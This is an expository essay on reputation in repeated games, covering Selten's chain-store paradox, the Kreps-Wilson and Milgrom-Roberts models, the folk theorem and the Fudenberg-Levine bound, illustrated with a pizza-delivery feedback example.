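# Reputation in repeated trade when buyer and seller each doubt the other's type

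## Repeated trade, hidden types and the chain-store paradox

A buyer who keeps going back to the same seller is playing what game theorists call a repeated game, in which two parties face the same choice over and over and each can base today's move on what the other did before. On any one occasion, the seller can save himself effort by handing over something shoddy. The buyer can complain or go elsewhere, but complaining is a little trouble and the alternative is more expensive. How much the seller can get away with depends on what she will put up with, which he doesn't know. She may be someone who complains every time, however much trouble it is. The buyer can't be sure of the seller's type either, since he may never improve, however often she complains.

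Reputation theory is the part of game theory that deals with such doubts. Economists developed its basic models in the early 1980s to explain how a large firm scares off competitors. Their main finding was that even a slight doubt about another player's type can change how everyone plays, because an ordinary player can gain by imitating a stubborn one.

### A single order

*Obtaining Reliable Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms* (Jurca and Faltings, 2011) gives a small example that illustrates most of the definitions. A hungry buyer can order a pizza for a price of 1, or drive to a restaurant where the same pizza costs 1.2 and is sure to be hot. A hot pizza is worth 2 to her and a cold one nothing. If she orders, the seller can send a courier at once, which costs him 0.8, or not bother, in which case the pizza arrives cold. Even a prompt courier is late one time in a hundred. The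 seller knows when a pizza is late, and he can admit it and refund her. If he keeps the money instead, she can file a negative report with the operator of the market's feedback system. The report hurts his future business and costs her a fine of 0.01. The operator penalizes both because it sees only that he claims good service and she denies it, so one of them must be lying but it cannot tell which.

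This single interaction is the stage game, which the two parties repeat. A strategy is a complete plan for playing it. The buyer's plan, for instance, covers whether to order, what to report after a hot pizza and what to report after a cold one. If she files no complaints, the average payoffs are as follows.

| What happens | Buyer | Seller |
|---|---|---|
| She goes to the restaurant | 0.8 | 0 |
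| He sends the courier at once and refunds late pizzas | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| He sends the courier at once and never refunds | 0.98 | 0.2 |
| He saves the effort and keeps the money | −1 | 1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which each is a best reply to the other. If the buyer and seller meet only once, trade breaks down. Once a cold pizza has arrived, the buyer gains nothing by complaining and loses 0.01, so she doesn't complain. The seller expects this and makes no effort to deliver promptly. The buyer expects that in turn, so she drives to the restaurant. She gets 0.8 and he gets 0, whereas prompt delivery and honest refunds would have given them 0.99 and 0.19.

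A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the other player can force on them when they respond as well as possible. The buyer's is 0.8, because she can always go to the restaurant instead. The seller's is 0, because he can always spend nothing and return the money.

The Stackelberg payoff is what a player would get by publicly committing to the best strategy before the other moves. *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1989) defines that strategy as the pure one (no randomising) to which a player "would most like to commit himself". Suppose the buyer could commit to reporting every cold pizza, and a negative report costs the seller more than the price of the pizza. His best reply is then to hurry and to refund, and she gets 0.99. The seller would instead commit to a prompt courier and no refunds. She would still order, since her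 payoff of 0.98 is higher than what she would get from the restaurant, and he would earn 0.2. He would do better still if he could commit to randomising. By skipping the effort on slightly fewer than one order in eleven, he would keep her average payoff just above 0.8 and raise his own to about 0.27.

### Many orders

When the pair trade again and again, each has to weigh later rounds against the present one. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of the next round relative to this one. It can stand for impatience, or for the chance that the market still exists next time, and it is lower for a buyer who orders rarely. If a player earns g₀ in the first round, g₁ in the next and so on, the normalised payoff is

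V = (1 − δ)(g₀ + δg₁ + δ²g₂ + …).

The factor (1 − δ) puts the total back on the scale of a single round, so a payoff of 0.8 in every round is worth exactly 0.8. If a buyer tries the seller once, gets a cold pizza, and eats at the restaurant from then on, her payoff with δ = 0.9 is 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.62. With δ = 0.99 it is about 0.78, close to the 0.8 she would get by never trying him, so a patient buyer loses little by experimenting.

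Repetition can make the trade viable. Suppose the seller always hurries and always refunds a late pizza, and the buyer leaves for good the first time he fails to refund one. He is most tempted to cheat when a pizza is already late. He can keep the price of 1 now, but he then loses 0.19 on every later order. Honesty is more profitable if 0.19 × δ/(1 − δ) is more than 1, so δ must be above roughly 0.84. Jurca and Faltings prove the general version of this condition. In their equilibrium the buyer never files a complaint, and the threat of her leaving keeps the seller honest.

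But repetition also supports many other arrangements. The folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew it long before anyone published it, covers every pair of average payoffs that the stage game can produce and that gives each player more than their minimax payoff. If the players are patient enough, each such pair is the outcome of some equilibrium of the repeated game. The proof uses the same idea as before, in which the players follow an agreed pattern and punish any departure severely enough to wipe out the gain.

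For the pizza trade, this means the buyer may average anything from about 0.8 to 0.99. In one equilibrium she gets hot pizzas and refunds. In another the seller cheats her on about one order in eleven, which is the most she tolerates, and he gets his 0.27. Both are stable with the same people and prices, and the theorem doesn't determine which one occurs. Wolitzky (2024) sums up the theorem as "anything goes" in *Lecture 9* of a graduate course at MIT. More patience makes the result even harder to predict because it enlarges the set of possible outcomes.

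### Selten's chain store

This form of the folk theorem applies to relationships with no fixed end. If everyone knows which round is the last, repetition may have no effect. The standard illustration, published by the German economist Reinhard Selten in 1978, is a chain store with branches in 20 towns. One local competitor in each town decides whether to open a rival shop. They decide in turn, and each can see what the others do. If a rival enters, the chain store either tolerates it or starts a price war that hurts both.

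Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, use simplified payoffs, with a greater than 1 and b between 0 and 1.

| What happens | Entrant | Monopolist |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 0 | a |
| Entrant comes in, monopolist acquiesces | b | 0 |
| Entrant comes in, monopolist fights | b − 1 | −1 |

An entrant that expects a fight with probability π gets b − π on average from entering, so b is the highest probability of a fight it will accept. Because a > 1, a fight that costs 1 is worth it if it keeps out even one later entrant.

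Played once, the game has two Nash equilibria. In one, the entrant comes in and the monopolist acquiesces, since a payoff of 0 is better than −1. In the other, the monopolist plans to fight any entry, so the entrant stays out. This plan is a best reply because it doesn't lower the monopolist's payoff as long as nobody enters. But it is a bluff, because the monopolist would not want to fight a rival who had actually entered. Game theorists therefore discard such equilibria and keep those in which every player would be willing to follow the plan at every point in the game.

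Even with twenty towns, the monopolist can't deter later entrants by fighting early ones. In the last town there is nobody left to deter, so the monopolist acquiesces and the last entrant comes in, whatever happened in the other nineteen towns. In the nineteenth town a fight would cost 1 and change nothing, because the last entrant is coming in anyway. So the monopolist acquiesces there as well, and the nineteenth entrant comes in. The same reasoning applies to the eighteenth town and so on back to the first, so every rival enters and the monopolist never fights. With Selten's own numbers, which Rosenthal (1981) reproduces in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, the store earns 2 in each town and 40 in all. It would have earned 100 if everyone had stayed away.

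Hardly anyone believes that people would play like this. In *The Chain Store Paradox*, Selten called it a "disturbing disagreement" between game-theoretic reasoning and plausible behaviour, and thought the explanation lay in the limits of human rationality. Wolitzky asks what entrant 101 should do in a game with 1,000 entrants if the first 100 came in and the store fought every one. Backward reasoning implies that it should enter, although the same reasoning wrongly predicted how the store would respond to each of the first 100. Trockel (1986), in *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited*, shows that fighting need not be foolish. Suppose the store fights the first seven rivals, earning nothing, and the next nine are then deterred from entering. Those nine towns bring in 45, already more than the 40 the store would earn by behaving peacefully throughout.

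The induction is valid. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, trace the problem to its assumption that the payoffs are common knowledge, meaning that every firm knows them, knows that the others know them, and so on without end. An entrant that is certain of the store's payoffs has nothing to learn from watching it. Even a hundred past fights, which the entrant could not explain, would not change what it expects the store to do next.

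Game theorists introduced doubt in more than one way. Rosenthal suggested that players should treat one another's future moves as uncertain. If the last entrant thinks there is a small chance of a fight, it has less to gain by entering. The store then has some reason to fight in the nineteenth town, which makes the nineteenth entrant warier than the last one, and the effect can build up towards the start of the game. This is plausible, but the result depends on how the probabilities are set, and Rosenthal deliberately offered no general rule for them. Trockel kept the payoffs fully known and changed the order of moves, so that the store settles its response before it learns whether the rival has entered. Deterrence then becomes an equilibrium, but peaceful entry remains one too, so the outcome is undetermined. The approach that became standard makes the players unsure who they are dealing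 with.

### Types and beliefs

A player's type is private information about that player, either their payoffs or a fixed way of playing. The normal type has ordinary payoffs and does whatever serves them best. A commitment type follows one strategy regardless of the payoff. Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, point out that there is little difference between odd payoffs and fixed behaviour, since a commitment type can always be described as someone who gets satisfaction only from one particular action. Before play begins, the other player assigns each type a probability, called the prior. In the pizza trade, μ_B is the seller's prior that the buyer is the honest type, who reports every cold pizza.

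The seller revises this number by Bayes' rule. Say μ_B is 0.1, and he believes that a normal buyer would report a cold pizza with probability 0.3. He delivers one and she reports it. An honest buyer would certainly have done so, and the updated probability is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3) ≈ 0.27.

A second complaint raises the seller's estimate that she is the honest type to about 0.55, and a third raises it to about 0.80. If she lets a cold pizza pass even once, the estimate drops to zero, because the honest type never would. Complaints raise the estimate because the seller thinks a normal buyer complains with a probability of only 0.3. If he thought normal buyers always complained too, his estimate would stay at 0.1, so a normal buyer could keep her reputation from collapsing by complaining but could not improve it.

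Games with hidden types need a stricter notion of equilibrium than Nash's, one that includes players' beliefs. Kreps and Wilson use sequential equilibrium, in which players who have to move hold some belief about what has happened so far and whom they are facing. These beliefs must follow from the equilibrium strategies by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. From every point onward, including points that the players never expect to reach, each player's strategy must be the best one given those beliefs. Bayes' rule doesn't apply after an event to which the strategies give probability zero, so the theorist has to choose the beliefs there. Kreps and Wilson concede that their own choice is "somewhat arbitrary", but some beliefs would not support the equilibrium.

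The chain-store result is very different in this model, where even a tiny chance that the monopolist enjoys fighting deters nearly all entrants until close to the end. The buyer in the pizza trade is in a similar position to the store. A complaint, like a price war, hurts both sides now, and it benefits her only if it changes how the seller treats her later.

### Two meanings of reputation

Economists use the word "reputation" in two ways, which Mailath and Samuelson distinguish. The first describes an equilibrium. In the arrangement where the pizza seller is always prompt for fear of losing his customer, one may say that he has a reputation for promptness that a single unrefunded cold pizza would destroy. This use is harmless but adds nothing to the analysis. The buyer knows the seller's payoffs from the start, so a thousand hot pizzas give her no new reason to expect the next one to be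 hot. The game that remains after those orders is identical to the game on the first day.

In its other meaning, reputation is the probability that the other side currently assigns to a player being a commitment type. Past play is now evidence about that hidden type. A player can build a reputation, benefit from it or lose it, and it can also change when nobody acts. *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* (Dilmé and Kolb, 2026) adds public news about the monopolist's type at the end of every round of the chain-store game. If the monopolist is normal, the news tends to reveal it. When fighting costs more than a certain amount, entrants are no longer fully deterred even in very long games, however patient the monopolist is.

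From here on, reputation means the belief. (It does not mean a seller's star rating either, which is a record of past reports and may or may not reveal anything about his type.)

Most of the theory lets only one player have a hidden type. In trade, buyer and seller can easily doubt each other's type, and then they want to be taken for incompatible types. The buyer would like the seller to think that she always complains, which would bring her 0.99 and leave him 0.19. He would like her to take him for what Jurca and Faltings call a greedy seller, one who always keeps her close to her minimax payoff of 0.8. While both keep pretending, she gets cold pizzas and pays fines, and he collects negative reports. Wolitzky calls it a natural guess that play in such games resembles a war of attrition, a contest in which both sides lose something as long as they continue and the first to give in loses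 the prize. The buyer's outcome then depends on who gives in first, the seller because he decides that she will never stop complaining, or the buyer because she decides that he will never improve.

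## How a small doubt about one player deters challengers

The case where both players doubt each other's type is easier to follow after the case where only one does. Kreps and Wilson change one assumption in Selten's chain-store game, making the entrants uncertain whether the monopolist dislikes price wars.

A weak monopolist has the ordinary payoffs. A strong monopolist gets −1 if it acquiesces and 0 if it fights, so it always fights. The monopolist knows its own type. The entrants initially believe it is strong with probability μ, and each sees the outcome of every earlier entry.

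The N entrants move in turn, from entrant N to entrant 1. This backward numbering keeps the algebra short. The monopolist's reputation when entrant n decides is pₙ. As before, the monopolist earns a > 1 in each town that nobody enters, and b is the highest probability of a fight at which an entrant is willing to enter.

### Working back from the last entrant

In the last town, a weak monopolist has no later entrants to deter, so it acquiesces, and only a strong one fights. Entrant 1 therefore comes in if p₁ is below b and stays out if p₁ is above b.

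One town earlier, a fight might keep entrant 1 away. If the monopolist's reputation is already above b, a weak monopolist fights, because fighting costs 1 but preserves its reputation and brings in a payoff of a.

The harder case is a reputation below b. If the entrants expected a weak monopolist always to fight here, entrant 1 would learn nothing from a fight and would come in anyway, so the monopolist would have wasted its money. If they expected a weak monopolist never to fight, a single fight would prove that the monopolist was strong. Entrant 1 would then stay out, so a weak monopolist would want to fight. Neither expectation can hold in equilibrium, so the weak monopolist has to randomise.

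The incumbent will randomise only if fighting and acquiescing give it the same payoff. This happens when fighting raises its reputation to exactly b, which makes entrant 1 indifferent between entering and staying out, and entrant 1 then stays out with probability 1/a. The incumbent earns a if entrant 1 stays out, so its expected gain is 1, equal to what it loses by fighting.

Entrant 2 can work out how likely a fight is. By Bayes' rule, a fight raises the reputation from p₂ to b only if the overall probability of a fight is p₂/b. Entrant 2 comes in only if this probability is below b, which means p₂ must be below b². The same argument gives a threshold of b³ for the third-last entrant, and so on back to the first.

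- Entrant n stays out if pₙ is above bⁿ and enters if it is below. If the two are equal, it stays out with probability 1/a.
- A weak monopolist fights for certain if pₙ is at least bⁿ⁻¹. Otherwise it fights with probability (1 − bⁿ⁻¹)pₙ / ((1 − pₙ)bⁿ⁻¹), which is zero in the last town.
- The monopolist's reputation doesn't change when nobody enters. A fight raises it to bⁿ⁻¹, or leaves it alone if it is already higher. One acquiescence sends it to zero for good.

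### The last four entrants

Kreps and Wilson trace the play for a prior of 1/10 and b = 1/2. The rows for entrants 2 and 1 assume that entrants 3 and 2 came in and that the monopolist has fought every entry so far.

| Entrant | Threshold bⁿ | Reputation | Chance that a weak monopolist fights | Overall chance of a fight | Entrant's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and earlier | 1/32 or less | 1/10 | 1 | 1 | Stays out |
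| 4 | 1/16 | 1/10 | 7/9 | 0.8 | Stays out |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1/10 | 1/3 | 0.4 | Enters |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0.5 | Stays out with probability 1/a |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.5 | Stays out with probability 1/a |

Entrant 4 is the first to whom a weak monopolist might give in, with probability 2/9. But a fight is still too likely, so entrant 4 stays out. The monopolist's reputation is therefore still 1/10 when entrant 3 decides. With so few towns left to protect, a weak monopolist now fights with probability only 1/3, so entrant 3 comes in.

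If the monopolist acquiesces, it reveals that it is weak, and entrants 2 and 1 both come in unopposed. If it fights, its reputation rises from 1/10 to 1/4, and entrant 2 is indifferent between entering and staying out. If entrant 2 stays out, the monopolist earns a but has no chance to build its reputation. Its reputation is still 1/4 in the last town, which is too low to deter entrant 1. Only a second fight would raise it to 1/2, which might keep entrant 1 out.

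In a game with Selten's twenty towns and a = 2, a weak monopolist would earn 34 from the first seventeen towns and, on average, nothing from the last three. If the entrants were certain that it was weak, it would earn nothing in any town.

### Why one in a thousand is enough

With b = 1/2, the threshold halves for each additional stage remaining. After ten halvings it is 1/1,024, just below one in a thousand. So if entrants think there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the monopolist is strong, and more than ten stages remain, even a weak monopolist would be sure to fight any entrant, so nobody enters. If the chance were one in a million, the same result would need only about ten more stages.

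A small doubt can deter entrants because a fight they thought unlikely is strong evidence about the monopolist's type. An entrant comes in only if it puts the chance of a fight at b or less. If the monopolist fights anyway, Bayes' rule multiplies its reputation by at least 1/b. With b = 1/2, its reputation at least doubles each time, and a probability that starts at one in a thousand can double only nine times before it would pass 1. So entrants can come in and be met with a fight they thought unlikely at most nine times, however many entrants there are.

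The size of the doubt needed to deter entrants depends on how tempting entry is. If b is 0.9, entrants accept a high risk of a fight, and each fight raises the monopolist's reputation by as little as a ninth. A prior of one in a thousand then deters entrants only while at least 66 stages remain. With twenty towns, the first entrant would stay out only if the prior were above about 12%.

The number of unprotected towns at the end depends on μ and b but not on N. These towns are a smaller share of a longer game, so a weak monopolist's average payoff per town approaches a as N grows. If μ is exactly zero, Selten's argument applies and the average is 0 for every N. The limiting average therefore jumps from 0 to a as soon as μ is positive. For a fixed N there is no such jump at zero, because once μ falls below bᴺ, the first entrant comes in and a weak monopolist again expects to earn nothing.

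These sums weight all towns equally. With a discount factor δ, a fight that deterred every future entrant would be worth at most δa/(1 − δ), which exceeds the 1 lost by fighting only if δ is above 1/(a + 1). A less patient monopolist acquiesces as soon as anyone enters. A more patient one still deters entrants when enough towns remain, although play in the last few towns can be more complicated.

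The result also relies on the monopolist keeping its reputation while nobody challenges it. Dilmé and Kolb add public news to the model, and a weak monopolist that fights then deters entry for only a limited time. If fighting costs the monopolist more than it gains from that time without entry, it faces entry in almost every round of a very long game.

The most useful extension for trade replaces the string of entrants with a single rival who has N chances to enter. Kreps and Wilson report that the equilibrium doesn't change, so a player can build a reputation just as well with one regular partner as with a series of strangers. This holds because the monopolist is certain of the rival's type. If it weren't, the rival would also have a reputation to protect.

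### Plausible beliefs

The game still has another Nash equilibrium, in which the player bluffs by planning to fight every challenger, but it is not a sequential equilibrium.

An odder equilibrium also passes that test. Suppose there are two entrants, *b* is 1/2, and the prior probability that the monopolist is strong is 2/3. Entrant 2 enters, and the monopolist acquiesces whether it is strong or weak, so entrant 1 keeps its estimate at 2/3 and stays out. If the monopolist had fought, entrant 1 would have lowered its estimate to 1/4 and entered. Even a strong monopolist therefore prefers to acquiesce, because doing so loses it 1 now but gains it *a* in the next town. Bayes' rule can't exclude the estimate of 1/4, because a fight has probability zero in this equilibrium.

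Here, entrant 1 unreasonably treats a fight as a sign of weakness, even though a strong monopolist likes to fight. Kreps and Wilson call beliefs plausible if replacing any acquiescence in the history with a fight never lowers the monopolist's reputation. They state that every sequential equilibrium with plausible beliefs produces the play described above, unless the prior equals one of the thresholds. They leave the proof, which is by induction, to the reader.

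Equilibrium only partly determines how entrants respond to events that never happen in it. If a monopolist that has already given in fights again, entrants may ignore it or become slightly more cautious, but they can't become too cautious. In the worked example, if such a fight against entrant 2 convinced entrant 1 that the monopolist was probably strong, a weak monopolist would have a reason to fight entrant 2, and the strategies would no longer be an equilibrium.

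### Richer types and missing common knowledge

In their companion paper, Milgrom and Roberts get a unique equilibrium without requiring that beliefs be plausible. Their established firm normally loses by fighting, by an amount that can take any value in a range, and entrants differ in how good their alternatives are. There is also a small probability, roughly ε, that the firm mechanically fights every time, and another small probability that it mechanically shares every market. Because the first kind of firm always fights, a fight by a firm that has never given in always has positive probability. Bayes' rule then determines what entrants should conclude from the fight, so they can't hold the perverse belief in the example above.

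Reputation in this model is a matter of degree. A firm fights if its cost of fighting is below a cut-off, which is higher when more markets remain. Each fight therefore reveals an upper limit on the firm's cost, and no player needs to randomise.

Milgrom and Roberts also calculate the most challenges a firm can face if it always fights. In their example, every entrant could earn at least three-quarters as much elsewhere as in a peacefully shared market, so none will enter if the chance of a fight is more than one in four. If ε is one in a thousand, at most four entrants will enter, however many markets there are. The limit rises to nine if ε is one in a million and fourteen if it is one in a billion.

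Because fights are rare, there is also little evidence about them. Government studies from the early twentieth century describe shipping lines that sent "fighting ships" to undercut newcomers, but Milgrom and Roberts admit it is hard to tell whether the lines also meant to deter other newcomers.

Another of their examples shows that deterrence can work even when every firm knows the truth. A peaceful firm faces two entrants. It loses 0.2 by fighting, gets 0 by sharing and earns 1 in a market nobody enters. An entrant gets 1 if the firm shares, 0 if it fights and 0.8 by staying out. The first entrant knows that the firm is peaceful. The second either knows this too or thinks the firm is equally likely to be peaceful or a predator. The firm considers these two cases equally likely.

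If the first entrant comes in and the firm shares, both entrants know that the firm is peaceful, and the second comes in too. If the firm fights, it loses 0.2, and an informed second entrant comes in regardless. An uninformed second entrant still sees even odds, so it expects 0.5 from entering and stays out. The firm's expected payoff from fighting is therefore −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3, so it fights. The first entrant foresees this and stays out, although it knows that the firm would rather share.

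When the second entrant is informed, all three firms know that the established firm is peaceful. The threat still works because the established firm doesn't know how much the second entrant knows. Backward induction fails here because the firms lack common knowledge. Kreps and Wilson consider common knowledge a very strong assumption for real life.

### A reputation for cooperating

A reputation can also help both sides. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) studies a game in which each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. A player who defects while the other cooperates gets more than 1, say 1.5, and the other gets less than 0, say −1. If both know the payoffs and which round is the last, they defect from the start, by backward induction.

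Suppose one player, the doubter, assigns a small probability μ to the partner being able to play only tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the doubter's previous move. An ordinary partner who defects without provocation reveals that they are not this type, and from then on both players defect and earn nothing. The ordinary partner therefore imitates tit-for-tat while many rounds remain. The doubter expects the partner to answer any defection with defection in the next round, and so has good reason to cooperate too.

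Kreps and colleagues prove an upper limit on the number of rounds in which anyone defects. The limit depends on μ and the payoffs but not on the length of the game, and it is much weaker than the one for the chain store. With the payoffs above and a μ of 1/10, their formula guarantees that the partner imitates tit-for-tat while more than 72 rounds remain. With a μ of 1/1,000, the figure is about 7,000. They concede that the bounds are loose, and cooperation may well last much longer than the bounds guarantee.

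In their second model, each player thinks that the other may simply enjoy mutual cooperation. Long cooperation is then one equilibrium, but there are others without it. If the doubt is about only one player, both defect throughout. The conclusion is weaker than in the tit-for-tat model, where long cooperation is certain if the game is long enough.

### Who chooses the types?

Kreps and Wilson expected readers to object that they had "loaded the deck", because their monopolist loses its reputation with one slip, has only two possible types and can choose between only two actions. They accept the first objection and suggest that reputation is powerful because it is fragile. In response to the second, they point to Milgrom and Roberts, who use a continuous range of types. They admit that having only two actions makes it easier for one type to imitate another, but doubt that their result depends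 on it.

Kreps and Wilson also raised a more serious worry that they could not answer. They suspected, but had not proved, that a theorist could get any result by choosing the small doubt cleverly. The analysis would then depend mainly on choosing the types, and "nothing in the theory of games will help one to do this." They avoided Rosenthal's ad hoc assumptions about how entrants would behave, but acknowledged that their own assumptions about what entrants believe were also ad hoc.

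Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) proved the suspicion largely right in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*. For any pair of average payoffs that the two-player folk theorem covers, a theorist can design a long but finite game in which both players are almost certainly normal and a sequential equilibrium gives average payoffs as close to that pair as desired.

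The simpler version of the proof covers payoffs that are better for both players than some equilibrium of the stage game. Each player has a small chance of being a "crazy" type, who follows an agreed pattern until somebody departs from it and then plays the stage-game equilibrium until the end. A normal player imitates this type while enough rounds remain, because departing brings a single gain and then lowers the payoff in every later round. The theorist can get a different outcome by giving the crazy type a different pattern, and because the theorist is free to choose the type, finite games can also produce the folk theorem's wide range of outcomes.

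This matters for the pizza trade because a theorist chose both types, the honest buyer and the greedy seller. Fudenberg and Maskin think the approach is still useful to anyone willing to say which kinds of irrationality are believable, since they can then judge an equilibrium by whether the type needed to support it is believable. The honest buyer is believable, because it is easy to imagine someone who complains about every cold pizza. The greedy seller is harder to believe in, since he has to know the least each buyer will accept and never give her more, even when this is unprofitable.

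## How long an opponent can stay unconvinced: the Fudenberg–Levine bound

In 1989 Fudenberg and Levine proved a result that depends much less on the theorist's choice of types. They looked for the least a patient player can earn, rather than working out exactly how everyone plays. That minimum depends on the probability of one particular commitment type, so the theorist doesn't have to settle which other types exist.

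### The theorem

A patient player faces a new opponent in each of infinitely many rounds. Each opponent cares only about their own round and can see everything that happened earlier. The two sides move at the same time. Opponents assign some positive probability μ to the type who always takes the Stackelberg action. The player may also be one of any number of other types.

Fudenberg and Levine prove that, for any ε > 0, a normal player whose discount factor is close enough to 1 gets at least the Stackelberg payoff minus ε in every Nash equilibrium. If the opponent has several best replies to the Stackelberg action, the bound uses the one that is worst for the player.

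Mailath and Samuelson explain the result with the product-choice game, in which a seller chooses high or low effort and a buyer chooses a customised or standard product. The seller's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Buyer picks customised | Buyer picks standard |
|---|---|---|
| High effort | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Low effort | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Low effort always earns the seller 1 more than high effort. The buyer prefers the customised product only if she thinks high effort is more likely than not. If they play once, he chooses low effort, she picks the standard product, and each gets 1. If he could commit to high effort, she would pick the customised product and he would get 2, which is his Stackelberg payoff.

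When buyers are sure that the seller is normal, the repeated game has equilibria that give a patient seller any payoff from 1 to 2. If buyers instead see any chance, however small, that he is a committed seller who always exerts high effort, then no equilibrium gives a normal seller much less than 2 once he is patient enough.

### Counting the surprises

The proof depends on a limit to how often buyers can be surprised. Manea (2016) derives this limit in a few lines in the MIT lecture slides *Reputation*.

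Suppose the seller makes a high effort in every round, whatever type he really is. Let μₜ be his reputation at the start of round t, and let πₜ be the probability that the buyer in that round gives to high effort, taking all his possible types together. A committed seller would make a high effort for certain, so by Bayes' rule

μₜ₊₁ = μₜ / πₜ.

The buyer's own choice doesn't appear in the formula. She doesn't know the seller's type when she chooses, so her choice contains no information about it.

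Applying the rule in every round from the first, where the reputation is μ, gives

μₜ₊₁ = μ / (π₀ × π₁ × … × πₜ).

A reputation is a probability and can't exceed 1, so the product on the right can never fall below μ. Now pick any level π below 1 and count the rounds in which the buyer gave high effort a probability of π or less. If there are n of them, the product is at most πⁿ, because none of the other factors is above 1. So πⁿ must be at least μ, which means that

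n ≤ ln μ / ln π.

With μ = 0.01 and π = 1/2, the limit is 6.64, so at most six buyers can think high effort is no more likely than low effort. More sceptical buyers learn faster, so at most three can give high effort a probability of only 0.3.

The chain-store monopolist whose reputation could double only nine times is a special case of this argument. The general version applies to every equilibrium, and its limit doesn't depend on how patient the seller is or on which other types are possible, because those types affect the count only through πₜ. But the lemma doesn't determine when the surprises happen, so the six sceptical buyers might come first or be scattered over thousands of rounds.

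### What the buyers learn

As Wolitzky points out, a long run of high effort convinces buyers that the seller will make a high effort, but not necessarily that he is committed.

In one equilibrium of the product-choice game, the normal seller also makes a high effort in every round. If he ever makes a low effort, he reveals that he is normal, and from then on he always makes a low effort and buyers pick the standard product. Doing so raises his payoff by 1 in that round but lowers it by 1 in every later round, so he won't do it if δ is at least 1/2. His reputation stays at 0.01 because both types behave identically. Buyers never learn which type he is, but they pick the customised product from the first round because they know he will make a high effort.

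That is enough for a buyer who plays once, since his type affects her only through his effort in that round. (One who planned to come back would also have to consider how he would treat her later.)

### From surprises to payoffs

A normal seller can always choose to imitate the committed type. Suppose this means at most K rounds in which buyers fail to give the best reply to high effort. In those rounds he gets at least some worst payoff w, and in all the others he gets at least the Stackelberg payoff, u\*. Discounting makes early losses the most expensive, so the worst case is that all K bad rounds come first. His payoff from imitation is then at least

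(1 − δᴷ)w + δᴷu\*.

In equilibrium his payoff can't be lower than this, because otherwise he would switch to imitating the committed type. As δ approaches 1, so does δᴷ, and the expression approaches u\*, which completes the proof. He doesn't necessarily imitate the committed type in every equilibrium, since another strategy may give him a higher payoff.

In the product-choice game, w is 0, the payoff from high effort when the buyer picks the standard product. With a prior of 0.01 there are at most six such rounds, so the guarantee is 2δ⁶, or about 1.47 if δ is 0.95 and 1.88 if δ is 0.99.

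| Prior | Most bad rounds | Guarantee at δ = 0.95 | At δ = 0.99 | At δ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 1.71 | 1.94 | 1.99 |
| 0.01 | 6 | 1.47 | 1.88 | 1.99 |
| 0.001 | 9 | 1.26 | 1.83 | 1.98 |
| 0.000001 | 19 | 0.75 | 1.65 | 1.96 |

The figure of 0.75 is useless, because the seller can get at least 1 by never making an effort. For any fixed δ, the guarantee disappears as the prior approaches zero, but it does so slowly, because the number of bad rounds grows only logarithmically as the prior shrinks. For a seller with δ = 0.999, the guarantee is nearly the same whether the prior is one in ten or one in a million.

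More patience narrows the possible outcomes here, which is nearly the reverse of the folk theorem, where it allows more of them. Manea also gives an upper bound for equilibria in which the seller doesn't randomise, and for almost all payoffs it converges to the same number as the lower bound. Wolitzky adds that the lower bound holds even without equilibrium, as long as buyers respond optimally to some strategy of the normal seller and the normal seller responds optimally to the buyers.

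The theorem also partly answers the complaint that theorists choose their types to suit their conclusions, because it still holds if a sceptic adds any number of odd types, as long as the Stackelberg type keeps some probability. In Wolitzky's view, the sets of types that Fudenberg and Maskin tailored to particular outcomes are special, and a wide range of types gives sharper predictions. The bound does not apply if the prior probability of the Stackelberg type is zero.

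### When buyers can't see the effort

Buyers usually see results, which depend partly on luck. Suppose high effort produces a good result two-thirds of the time and low effort produces one a third of the time. Buyers see all earlier results but never the effort.

A seller's reputation can now fall even if he always makes a high effort. Suppose it is 0.01 and buyers expect a normal seller to make a low effort. A good result then roughly doubles it, to 0.020, and a bad one roughly halves it, to 0.005. A seller who keeps making a high effort gets two good results for every bad one on average, so his reputation tends to rise.

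Fudenberg and Levine extended their theorem to such cases in 1992. Their method, as Wolitzky describes it, uses the theory of martingales, a branch of probability that deals with quantities like a gambler's fortune in a fair game. If the seller always acts like the committed type, his reputation rises on average from round to round. Then, with high probability, buyers' forecasts of the result are far wrong in no more than a fixed number of rounds, and this limit again does not depend on δ.

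Gossner (2011), in *Simple bounds on the value of a reputation*, introduced a different method based on relative entropy, a measure from information theory of how badly a forecast fits the truth. If results really follow the probabilities p and someone forecasts q, the relative entropy is

d(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln [p(x) / q(x)],

where the sum is over all possible results x. It is zero if the forecast is right and positive otherwise. Mailath and Samuelson set out the argument, which has two main steps.

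The first step is to bound the total error in a buyer's forecast of the whole sequence of results over any number of rounds. She gives prior probability μ to the committed type, who always makes a high effort. If the seller does always make a high effort, her forecast is a mixture that gives weight μ to the true distribution, so she gives any sequence of results at least μ times its true probability. The ratio inside the logarithm, the true probability divided by hers, is therefore at most 1/μ, and the total error is at most −ln μ. With a prior of 0.01, this bound is 4.61 for any number of rounds.

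The second step uses the chain rule, by which the error in forecasting the whole sequence equals the sum of the expected errors in forecasting each round from the ones before. The buyers' expected errors therefore total at most 4.61 across all rounds, so they can't keep making large ones.

If buyers can see the effort, a buyer who picks the standard product must have given high effort a probability of at most 1/2, so her error is at least ln 2, or 0.69. Dividing 4.61 by 0.69 gives 6.64, the same limit as before.

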